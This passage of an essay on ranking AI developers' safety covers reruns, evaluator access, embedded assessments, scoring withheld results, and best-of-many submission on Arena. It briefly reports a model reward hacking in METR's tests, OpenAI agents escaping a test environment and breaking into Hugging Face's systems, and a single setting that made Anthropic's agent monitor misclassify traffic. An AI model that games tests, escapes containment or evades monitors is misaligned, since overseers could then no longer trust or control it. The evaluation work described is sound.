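| 0% to 100% | ±6 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |

The evaluator can also report how much hidden variation would reverse the order of a particular pair. A leads B by 6 points, so the order holds as long as each score is off by less than 3 points, which is true when short tasks make up between 25% and 75% of the tasks. D's lead over A disappears if each score is off by half a point. A reader could reasonably rely on A ranking above B but not on D ranking above A.

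These ranges depend on the assumed limit. The 24-point limit comes from A's results, but B's gap between short and long tasks is 40 points, so the limit is too low for B. An evaluator should test a sample from each developer before setting the limit, or use the largest gap it has seen. The ranges also leave out random error, which the evaluator has to add. But they can be too wide, because they allow for a different hidden mix of tasks for each developer. If all the developers took the same tasks, their shares of short tasks would be equal, and many of the reversals in the table could not happen.

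### Rerunning tests under equal conditions

The evaluator can equalize the hidden mix by running the same tasks on every developer's models. E and F would then have to take both halves, and they would show gains of 0 and 2 points, respectively. This ranks them correctly even if the evaluator never finds out which tasks are easy.

Unlike hospital regulators, AI evaluators can also run the comparison system on the same tasks that the developer's model attempted, provided the developer hands them over. If the evaluator subtracts the comparison system's result on each task instead of an average, γ shrinks to almost zero, and E's easy half shows its true loss of 5 points.

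According to OpenAI's playbook, a controlled comparison must keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one scaffold (OpenAI calls it a harness) or a set of scaffolds chosen in advance. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units in which models read and write text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that ran such a test on a small budget would make its model look less dangerous than it is.

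Reruns take staff time as well as computing, because someone has to read what the models did. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it evaluated models again instead of mixing old and new results, so this work has to be repeated with every revision.

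Equal conditions may still favour one developer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better at long cyber tasks when the scaffold condenses earlier context while keeping the important parts, so testing it on a shared scaffold without this feature would understate its ability. OpenAI gives its own open-source Codex CLI as an example of a shared scaffold for coding agents. But a tool built by one competitor may suit that competitor's models, so a ranking that includes OpenAI should probably use at least one other scaffold.

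Reruns raise few confidentiality objections because the evaluator needs only the interface that customers use, or an early version of it. Their main weakness is that this access lets the evaluator see what the model returns, but not whether similar tasks were in its training data or how the developer uses the model internally.

### Deeper access and levels of assurance

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide outside access into three levels. At AL1, evaluators can only query the model, and they get minimal information about it. At AL2, they also see some of its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information about how the developer trained and tested it. At AL3, they see all of its internals, can retrain it, and get comprehensive information.

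Each level of access uncovers different hidden conditions. Even at AL1, a developer can provide a version without refusals, which shows what the safeguards were blocking. Information about training data helps an evaluator judge whether the model has seen the tests before, and the developer's internal results can reveal tests that the developer left out. Evaluators with access to internals can find weaknesses that queries alone miss. More time helps at every level, because evaluators can fix broken tests and rerun them. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

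Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, that a malicious tester could use a version without refusals for a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how between them. Developers can reduce these risks with interfaces that allow analysis without releasing the model's weights, temporary accounts, access logs and non-disclosure agreements. But company staff have to set these up, and those who know how may be busy. Cryptographic tools that would let outsiders check a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow for routine use on large models.

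*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how far their conclusions rest on the company's word. It recommends AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so an evaluator who ranks developers can't currently guarantee that a determined one hasn't deceived them.

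An auditor might also go easy on a company that pays it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want findings to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days.

An evaluator can avoid penalising a developer for allowing access by letting that access narrow the developer's range of ranks instead of lowering its score. Suppose only D lets an auditor confirm that half of its agent tasks were short. If the other developers' shares of short tasks could still be anywhere from 30% to 70%, D's range shrinks from 1–3 to 1–2. The developers that refuse access keep their wide ranges. This gives a good developer a reason to allow access, although a developer that knows its true score is lower than its published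 one would still prefer to refuse.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and no test of the finished model would have found it.

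The other case followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so they depended on what OpenAI gave them. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

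Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This is a strong argument for embedding evaluators, but it matters less for a ranking of released models. If a ranking covers only how models behave for customers, giving every developer equal reruns will probably improve it more than embedding an evaluator at the company. A ranking that claims to cover a developer's safety as a whole needs evidence from inside the company.

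Developers object that visiting evaluators will overhear trade secrets, find things that could embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits, and take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues answer the first objection with supervised workspaces, company laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Banks and nuclear plants already admit inspectors on similar terms. Charnock and colleagues largely concede that an assessment could embarrass the company, because one that could never find anything bad would be worthless. But as long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that agrees to one takes on legal and reputational risks that its rivals avoid.

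In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic went further in carrying this out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from October, states the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

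Anthropic's other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish. Anthropic also pays Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this alongside an open letter in which evaluators argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer. Their argument is sound, although the evaluators who signed the letter have an interest in keeping consultants out. A ranking should therefore give more weight to METR's findings than to Accenture's.

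OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six worked at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own safety training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

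OpenAI's terms for Apollo are tighter than Anthropic's terms for METR. Boise State Public Radio (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects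 to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's right to describe its own limits may be the most useful term for anyone compiling a ranking. If Apollo reports that it could not examine a question, the evaluator can widen OpenAI's range of ranks instead of treating the lack of findings as a good result.

By late November 2026, two leading developers had let outsiders in under voluntary arrangements, largely on their own terms. The assessments don't yet support a comparison between the two, because METR has broad access to Anthropic's risk evidence, while its first planned assessment at OpenAI concerns a single large training run. A much smaller job would be more useful for a ranking. The same assessor could visit every developer and check the same few entries in the record, such as the model version, the mix of tasks and the list of tests that the developer ran but left out.

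## Scoring results that a developer withholds

When a developer withholds the result for a condition, the evaluator can drop that condition and average the rest, score it at the baseline (as if the developer had only matched the comparison system), or score it at a worst value announced in advance. Only the last rule gives a developer a reason to publish a result below the baseline.

### Three rules for a missing condition

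Suppose the reference population has two equally common conditions. Developer G's model is 10 points safer than the comparison system in the first and 8 points less safe in the second, so its average gain is 1 point. Developer H's model is 2 points safer in both, so its average gain is 2 points and it should rank first. The evaluator's worst value is −10.

| Rule for a gap | G publishes both | G withholds the second | H publishes both | H withholds one | Order after each makes its best choice |
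|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 1 | **10** | 2 | 2 | G first, 10 to 2 |
| Baseline | 1 | **5** | **2** | 1 | G first, 5 to 2 |
| Worst value | **1** | 0 | **2** | −4 | H first, 2 to 1 |

Dropping a withheld result from the average is the worst of the three rules, because it rewards a developer for hiding any result below its own average, even one that beats the comparison system. For example, Developer B from the earlier sections would raise its score from 83% to 96% by withholding its agent result. Under the baseline rule, Developer B would publish that result because it beats the comparison system's.

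The baseline rule fails only when a developer does worse than the comparison system on some test, as G does. But readers of a safety ranking most need to see those results.

All this fits into one formula if the evaluator gives every gap the same score, *m*. A developer publishes a result when its gain τ(*x*) is above *m* and withholds it otherwise, so the best score it can get is

E[max(τ(*X*₀), *m*)]

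Under the baseline rule *m* is zero. This explains why Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues, which says that reweighted total gain puts agents in the right order, requires gains to be nonnegative. In their model a hospital scores zero for a patient it turns away. If no gain is negative, then max(τ, 0) is just τ, and the score is the average gain. If some gains are negative, the developer replaces them with zeros, which is how G gets 5 instead of 1. (The order survives if one developer is at least as good in every condition, because it is still at least as good after both have replaced their losses with zeros.)

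If *m* is no higher than the lowest of the developers' gains, max(τ, *m*) equals τ again. A low enough worst value therefore ranks developers correctly even when some gains are negative. Wang and colleagues don't make this extension, which assumes that every developer has all its results and can publish them at no cost.

G has a reason to publish its second result, a loss of 8 points, only if the worst value is below −8. With a worst value of −5, G would withhold the result, score 2.5 and beat H. With −7, G would still withhold it and score 1.5, so H would lead but nobody would learn about the loss.

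The evaluator doesn't know the worst gain in advance, so the only value sure to be low enough is the gain for a safety rate of 0%. If the comparison system is safe in 60% of tasks, that is a gain of −60 percentage points. A milder choice is the worst result that any developer has published, but a developer with an even worse result would then benefit from withholding it. If every developer with a bad result withholds it, the worst published result will be quite good.

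Assigning a worst value would be a serious mistake in the hospital model, because a hospital might avoid the penalty by operating on patients it would harm. A test harms no users, so the same rule does no such damage in a safety ranking, as long as the evaluator applies it only where people can use the developer's model. If G blocked its model from running as an agent, and agent tests were the second condition, people would use something else for those tasks. The baseline would then be the right score, and G would deserve its 5 and its first place. The evaluator would need evidence that the block works, because otherwise a developer could change a −60 to a zero just by prohibiting agent use in its terms of use.

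Leaving a developer unranked is reasonable if it had no fair chance to take a test, but too generous if it refused, since a developer that expects to come last would rather have no rank.

### Why silence should give bad results away

The evaluator might not need a rule for scoring withheld results if readers drew the right conclusion from a missing result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that readers will do this under certain conditions. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applies the argument to a salesman, but it works the same way for a safety test.

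Suppose five developers' models behave safely in 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of agent tests. Each developer knows its own rate. Readers know the five rates but not which developer has which, and nobody can publish a false number.

1. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer has the average rate, 70%. The developers at 90% and 80% do better by publishing.
2. Readers now know that the three silent developers average 60%, so the one at 70% publishes.
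3. The remaining two average 55%, so the one at 60% publishes.
4. Only the developer at 50% is still silent, and readers can work out its rate.

Economists call this unraveling. A developer that withholds its result ends up with the lowest rate in the group, the same rate the worst-value rule would give it.

Milgrom's proof is more general. A salesman knows several facts about a product and earns more when a buyer orders more. He can be vague or say nothing about a fact, but he can't lie. Since he could always reveal everything, whatever he says must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full truth would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. Since it is also right on average across products, it can never be too high either, so it must match the truth every time. This works because the buyer reacts to silence with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism"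 and assumes that the missing fact is as bad as it could be.

Some of Milgrom's assumptions matter for a ranking. One is that sellers can't lie, which for ordinary products depends on laws against fraud, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out. Another is that the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom admits that his model takes this to an extreme, since the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know." A reader of a developer's safety report can't check that claim.

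The third is that the buyer can take in everything the salesman might say. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. If a developer has results for twelve hazards and readers will look at only three, the developer will show them the best three. A ranking can help because an evaluator can take in all twelve results and combine them into one total.

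### Why developers stay silent anyway

A developer may be silent because it has no result, and Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility is enough to stop the unraveling. Suppose one in ten developers in the example has never run the agent test, and readers can't tell which. Readers will then assume that a silent developer's rate is about 57%, so the developer at 50% looks better by staying silent. If half the developers have no result, readers will assume about 66%, and the developer at 60% also looks better by staying silent.

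Publishing also has drawbacks. A developer has to write up the test, answer questions about it and perhaps reveal something useful to competitors. If these drawbacks are as bad for a developer as a 12-point drop in the score readers assign it, the unraveling stops after the developers at 90% and 80% have published. The developer at 70% would end up with the equivalent of 58% by publishing, compared with 60% by staying silent.

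*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists further reasons for withholding information, drawn from the economic literature. A firm with good news may stay silent because, if it disclosed now, it would have to explain its silence later when the news is bad. A drug company may say nothing about health risks for fear of lawsuits. The best firms may stay silent to set themselves apart from middling ones that are eager to publish. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds the case of a firm that doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. An AI developer could easily be in that position if its model has a high refusal rate, which might please a regulator but annoy customers.

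A developer can also avoid running the test, so that nobody can ask for the result. A rule that forces developers to publish whatever they find may encourage this, because the possible gains and losses in reputation from testing cancel out on average. A developer that is free to withhold a bad result has something to gain by testing. The worst-value rule avoids this problem because it treats a test the developer never ran the same way as a result it withheld.

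### How readers treat missing results

Jin and colleagues tested whether unraveling happens when none of these obstacles is present. In a laboratory, they paired 212 New York University students at random, with new pairs in each of 45 rounds. In each round, one student (the sender) saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, at no cost. The other (the receiver) then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for more accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Students switched between the two roles, so they knew what the other side was trying to do, but they didn't learn the results of each round.

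Senders almost always reported 4s and 5s, but they reported 3s 88.6% of the time, 2s 40.8% and 1s 5.7%. If unraveling had been complete, they would have reported every number above 1, and receivers would have read silence as a 1. The average unreported number was 1.58, but receivers guessed 2.02 on average. Only a fifth of the guesses were 1, and almost as many were 3, the average of all five numbers. This suggests that some receivers learned nothing from the silence.

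Even a small error of 0.44 on a scale from 1 to 5 was enough to stop the unraveling. A sender with a 2 could expect a guess of about 2 by saying nothing, and so had no reason to report. Results did not differ significantly in a second experiment at Harvard with 120 people, many of them not students.

Jin and colleagues also tested ways to make receivers more sceptical. Telling them the average number that senders had reported made no difference. Showing them how often senders had reported and withheld each number helped, and senders then reported more often. Revealing the true number after every round also moved behaviour towards full disclosure. The published version of the study, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), adds that senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Senders withheld bad numbers because they correctly expected receivers not to be sceptical enough.

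An evaluator could try the measure that worked by publishing how often developers withheld good, middling and bad results, once it has obtained those results later, for example by running the tests itself. But this would take years of data, and it would still rely on people reading the figures. Giving missing results the worst value when calculating the ranking seems more dependable, since many people will look only at the order of developers.

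AI users don't seem to demand much disclosure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. About a quarter had no section or field specifically about safety. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the documentation covered safety and related topics. The study measured coverage by counting keywords, which is crude, and all 500 models were popular, so it can't show what happens to models that hardly anyone downloads. But if users strongly avoided models with little safety documentation, there would probably be some sign of it even among these 500.

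### The "Market for Lemons" experiment

People could still benefit from disclosure that somebody else requires. Erlei and colleagues measured this benefit directly in the experiment mentioned in the first section. They named the experiment after the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones (the "lemons").

The 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and participants weren't told how many.

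Some groups saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label. The label was only partly informative because a third of the lemons also had high accuracy scores, as can happen when a system does well on a benchmark but has learned from poor data. Another group, whose systems included nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's data, which was enough to identify the good one. Each correct decision earned 30 coins.

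| Lemons in ten | Extra coins per ten decisions with accuracy labels | Share of lemons among systems with a high label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.4 | 1 in 8 |
| 6 | 23.8 | 2 in 6 |
| 9 | 8.0 (not significant) | 3 in 4 |

With three lemons, the labels added about 1.2 correct decisions out of ten. They helped people who delegated choose better systems, but didn't make people delegate more often. Without labels, participants learned very little from experience, and their estimates of how many systems were lemons hardly improved over the 30 rounds.

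The benefit shrank as lemons became more common. I suspect this is mostly because of the last column, which follows from the experiment's design. With nine lemons, someone who picked at random among the systems with a high label would get a lemon three times out of four. A ranking that drops missing conditions and averages the rest has much the same problem, because it shows readers the results that look good and leaves out what would distinguish good developers from bad ones. It will do the most damage when many developers have bad results to hide.

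Full information raised earnings much more. Among participants who faced nine lemons, those who also saw data quality earned 91.4 coins more per ten decisions than those who saw nothing. But they didn't make full use of what they saw. They could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned about a fifth less than they could have.

Erlei and colleagues decided which labels each group in their experiment saw, and the labels were always true. No seller chose what to show, so the experiment doesn't test how people interpret silence. It supports requiring disclosure, while the evidence that readers are too trusting comes from Jin and colleagues. Erlei and colleagues also review field evidence that bears on both points. When nutrition labels were voluntary, food companies with healthy products tended to publish them and those with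 unhealthy products often didn't. Demand shifted when labels became mandatory.

### Objections to the worst value

As the section on reweighting showed, a developer that can't afford every test may rank too low even when a gap counts as zero. A worst value makes this worse, so the ranking would partly measure how much money developers have. Suppose a small developer would gain 10 points in the first condition and 6 in the second but can afford only the first test. Its true average is 8, well ahead of H, but with a worst value of −10 it would score 0 and rank below H. With −60 it would score −25.

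When a developer says it can't afford a test, it is better for the evaluator to offer to run the test itself, at no charge to small developers, than to excuse the missing result. If evaluators accepted that excuse, a developer with a bad result could use it too and pass as untested, which is the problem Dye identified. A developer that accepts the offer gets its real score, and if it refuses, it can no longer blame the cost, so assigning it the worst value is much easier to justify.

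As with the reruns in the previous section, an evaluator can run many of these tests with a customer's access, but the staff time is expensive. An evaluator with little money should probably keep its list of required conditions short so that it can afford to run the missing tests itself.

The other main objection is that some results are dangerous to publish. If a developer reported that its model was unusually good at helping with one step in making a pathogen, attackers would learn which model to use and what to use it for. Often the danger lies mainly in the tasks and the model's answers, so the developer could publish the score and keep the rest private. If the score is also sensitive, the developer could submit it in confidence to the evaluator, who would use the real figure in the total but not publish it. A developer that refused to do this would get the worst value.

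Readers can often work out a result that a developer submits confidentially. If G's first gain of 10 and its total score of 1 were both public, anyone could calculate that its second gain was −8. Publishing only G's rank instead of its total score would still reveal that its second gain was less than −6, because G ranks below H, which scored 2. The evaluator can reveal less by combining several confidential conditions into one figure, or by using them only for a pass mark. But the less it publishes, the more readers have to trust that it calculated the scores correctly.

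A developer can avoid the worst value by publishing almost anything. If a missing result loses it 60 points, it will score much better with a test of five easy tasks than with no test. The evaluator therefore has to set a minimum standard, such as the number of tasks and the main fields of the record, and treat any result below it as missing. A developer might also run a proper test on many versions of its model and publish only the best result, which the next section covers.

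### Registering tests before they are run

The worst-value rule works only for conditions on the evaluator's list. If a developer runs twenty tests of its own and publishes the five that went well, the other fifteen leave no empty cells in the table. Registration could address this by having the developer record each test in a public register before running it. The entry would state which model version the developer will test, under what conditions, on how many tasks, how it will score the answers and when it will publish. If the date passes without a result, everyone can see that the result is missing, and the evaluator can apply the worst value.

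A complete register would let readers tell whether a developer has reported everything, which Milgrom's model assumes they can do. It would also make it harder for a developer to claim that it has no result, because the developer would have to explain why it never ran a test it had planned.

Medicine has used registration on a large scale. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials whose researchers hadn't registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 United States law also requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on a public website, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date.

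The problem these rules address was severe. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. The FDA had records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged about half of them positive. Companies had published all but one of the positive trials. Of the 36 others, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. As a result, 94% of the published trials seemed positive.

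The comparison was possible only because companies had to tell the FDA about their trials in advance and later submit the results. Confidential submission worked better here than voluntary publication, because the regulator could judge the drugs on complete evidence while doctors couldn't.

Compliance with the newer rules on reporting clinical trials has been patchy. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report under the American law and found that only 41% had done so on time and 64% had reported at all. The law was not enforced much. A safety ranking is easier to enforce, because the evaluator can penalize withheld results automatically, without going to court.

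But registration will be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee, so a company can't easily run one in secret and register it afterwards if the results are good. A developer can run many safety tests in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing. It could try a test privately, register it only if the model did well, and then run it again for the record. The evaluator can prevent this for its own tests by releasing the tasks only after the developer has registered. When the tasks are already public, registration mostly catches developers that change their minds about publishing after seeing a bad result, and does little to stop those that planned to hide bad results from the start.

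## Handling developers that submit many versions of a model

A developer can report every condition on the evaluator's list and still get a higher score than it deserves by testing many versions of its model and submitting the one that scored best. Most of the evidence comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website that ranks chat models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The same statistical problem affects any score that depends partly on luck, but the size of the effect on Arena can't be carried over to a safety ranking because Arena measures users' preferences rather than safety.

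### Why the best of several scores is too high

A measured score is a model's true score plus some luck. As the first section showed, a developer that picks the highest-scoring of ten equally safe versions will probably pick one whose measured score is above its true score.

To see why, let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a single score is no higher than *x*. The chance that all ten scores are no higher than *x* is *F*(*x*)^10, which is smaller. The best of the ten is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed *x*, and its average is higher.

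If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected excess depends only on the number of versions and the standard error. For ten versions, it is about 1.54 standard errors. In the section on reweighting, developer B had a true score of 83% with a standard error of 2.3 points. The table shows what B could expect if it submitted identical versions and kept the highest score.

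| Versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | B's expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 84.3% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 85.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86.6% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 87.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 88.2% |

With 27 versions, B would on average score higher than developer C, whose true score is 87%, without making its model any safer. The first few versions add the most to B's score. Running more tests on each version reduces the excess, since quadrupling the number of tests would halve the standard error.

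If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if true scores vary between versions as much as luck makes a single version's score vary, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical version is real, and the other half would disappear in a new test.

Repeated submission is more dangerous when the evaluator uses a pass mark. In the earlier example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 30,000 runs would miss the failure 5% of the time. If the developer could submit ten versions with this failure, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

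### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of matches. Each model *j* has a quality *R*ⱼ, and the chance that a user prefers it to model *k* is

P(*j* beats *k*) = exp(*R*ⱼ) / (exp(*R*ⱼ) + exp(*R*ₖ))

If *R*ⱼ is 0.576 higher than *R*ₖ, for example, users will prefer *j* about 64% of the time. Arena reports scores on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where this difference is 100 points. Arena estimates the qualities by picking the values that make the recorded votes most likely. Unlike a simple win rate, these estimates account for how strong each model's opponents were.

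The leading models have similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. That is a lead of about 56 rating points over 19 places, or roughly 3 points per place. A little luck can therefore move a model several places.

### Unreleased versions on Arena

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names before deciding what to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much developers used this option. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Their data covered about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025.

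Arena removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues looked for them by asking the site's anonymous models who they were. They collected 5,864 comparisons this way from January to March 2025. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so these comparisons didn't affect the ranking. They found 27 unreleased versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic groups. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

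These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Singh and colleagues had to reassign some of Arena's own experimental systems, whose answers named OpenAI or Google as the developer. They also never saw the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so they can't show how much Meta gained.

To estimate the possible gain, they simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1,200. In their summary, they report that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text they report a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. If the scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the two figures can't both describe the same family of versions.

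They also ran two live experiments. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. This supports the basic argument, because a developer who could discard the lower score would have gained from luck. But with a standard error of 11, luck alone would produce a gain of about 17 points from ten versions, which suggests that it can't produce anything like 100.

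The other experiment used two slightly different versions of Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. This gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so part of it is probably a real difference in how much users liked them.

Submitting more versions also gives a developer more of the users' prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. To see how useful such data could be, Singh and colleagues varied the share of Arena data in a small model's training examples. With 70%, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B in 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, up from 23.5% with none. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. A safety evaluator should expect similar gains on its own test if developers can see the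 tasks each time they submit a version.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations:

1. Publish the score of every version tested, including unreleased ones, and never let a developer withdraw a score.
2. Set a public limit on unreleased versions, such as three at a time for each developer.
3. Retire the same share of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models.
4. Choose which models to compare by how uncertain their scores are, instead of showing the big companies' models more often.
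5. List every retired model. Singh and colleagues counted 205 that Arena had stopped showing without notice, while its official list had 47.

Only the first two deal directly with repeated submission. The others are meant to give developers equal access to data and keep older models' scores comparable with those of newer models.

### Arena's reply and later policy

Arena replied that its rules weren't secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, had published a policy in March 2024 that let developers test unreleased models anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Arena said that any developer could submit as many versions as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, so the earlier policy presumably hadn't made this clear.

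Arena's criticism of the simulation is stronger. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the scores vary, and that Singh and colleagues chose the amount of variation. Arena simulated identical models using real votes as a starting point, and found that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes gave a gain of about 11 points. This seems a much better estimate of the effect of luck on Arena. But at 3 points per place, 11 points could still move a model up three or four places near the top. With scores as noisy as those of the two Aya copies, testing 50 versions would add about 25 points.

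The note also argues that a developer does nothing wrong by using Arena to find a better version, because a benchmark is meant to help people find the best model. This is right to the extent that the versions really differ. A safety evaluator should also welcome pre-release tests that lead a developer to release a safer version. But the evaluator has to separate that improvement from luck, and can't do so using the score that the developer used to choose the version.

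The programmer Simon Willison objected on his weblog that Arena had avoided what he considered the most interesting point, the unpublished scores of the versions that developers discard. LMArena, as the site was then called, said it left them out because it publishes scores only for models that the public can use, so that people can check the results themselves. This makes sense for users, who can't choose an unreleased model, but it leaves them unable to tell whether a high score came from one attempt or 27.

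Arena did change how it treats a version after release. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026, drops the ten-version threshold. Any model that was tested anonymously now has a preliminary score until it receives "enough" fresh votes, a number the policy doesn't specify. Developers may still test several versions, with no fixed limit, and receive the results privately. But once a model is public, its developer can't stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score.

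Fresh votes remove the bias only if Arena leaves the old votes out of the final score, and the policy doesn't specify whether it does. Suppose a model's first 3,000 votes overstate its score by 11 points. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes and counts all 5,000 together, the score will still be about 7 points too high. Hays and colleagues likewise say that developers can't benefit from lucky pre-release scores as long as the public ranking uses only fresh data.

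### Copies entered openly

Hays and colleagues studied another way to get extra chances, without secrecy. In their setup, every version a developer submits appears in the public ranking, but a developer can submit several identical copies, or clones. Developers want the top model in some category, such as all models, open-weight models or models below a certain price, so they benefit from their best result rather than their average.

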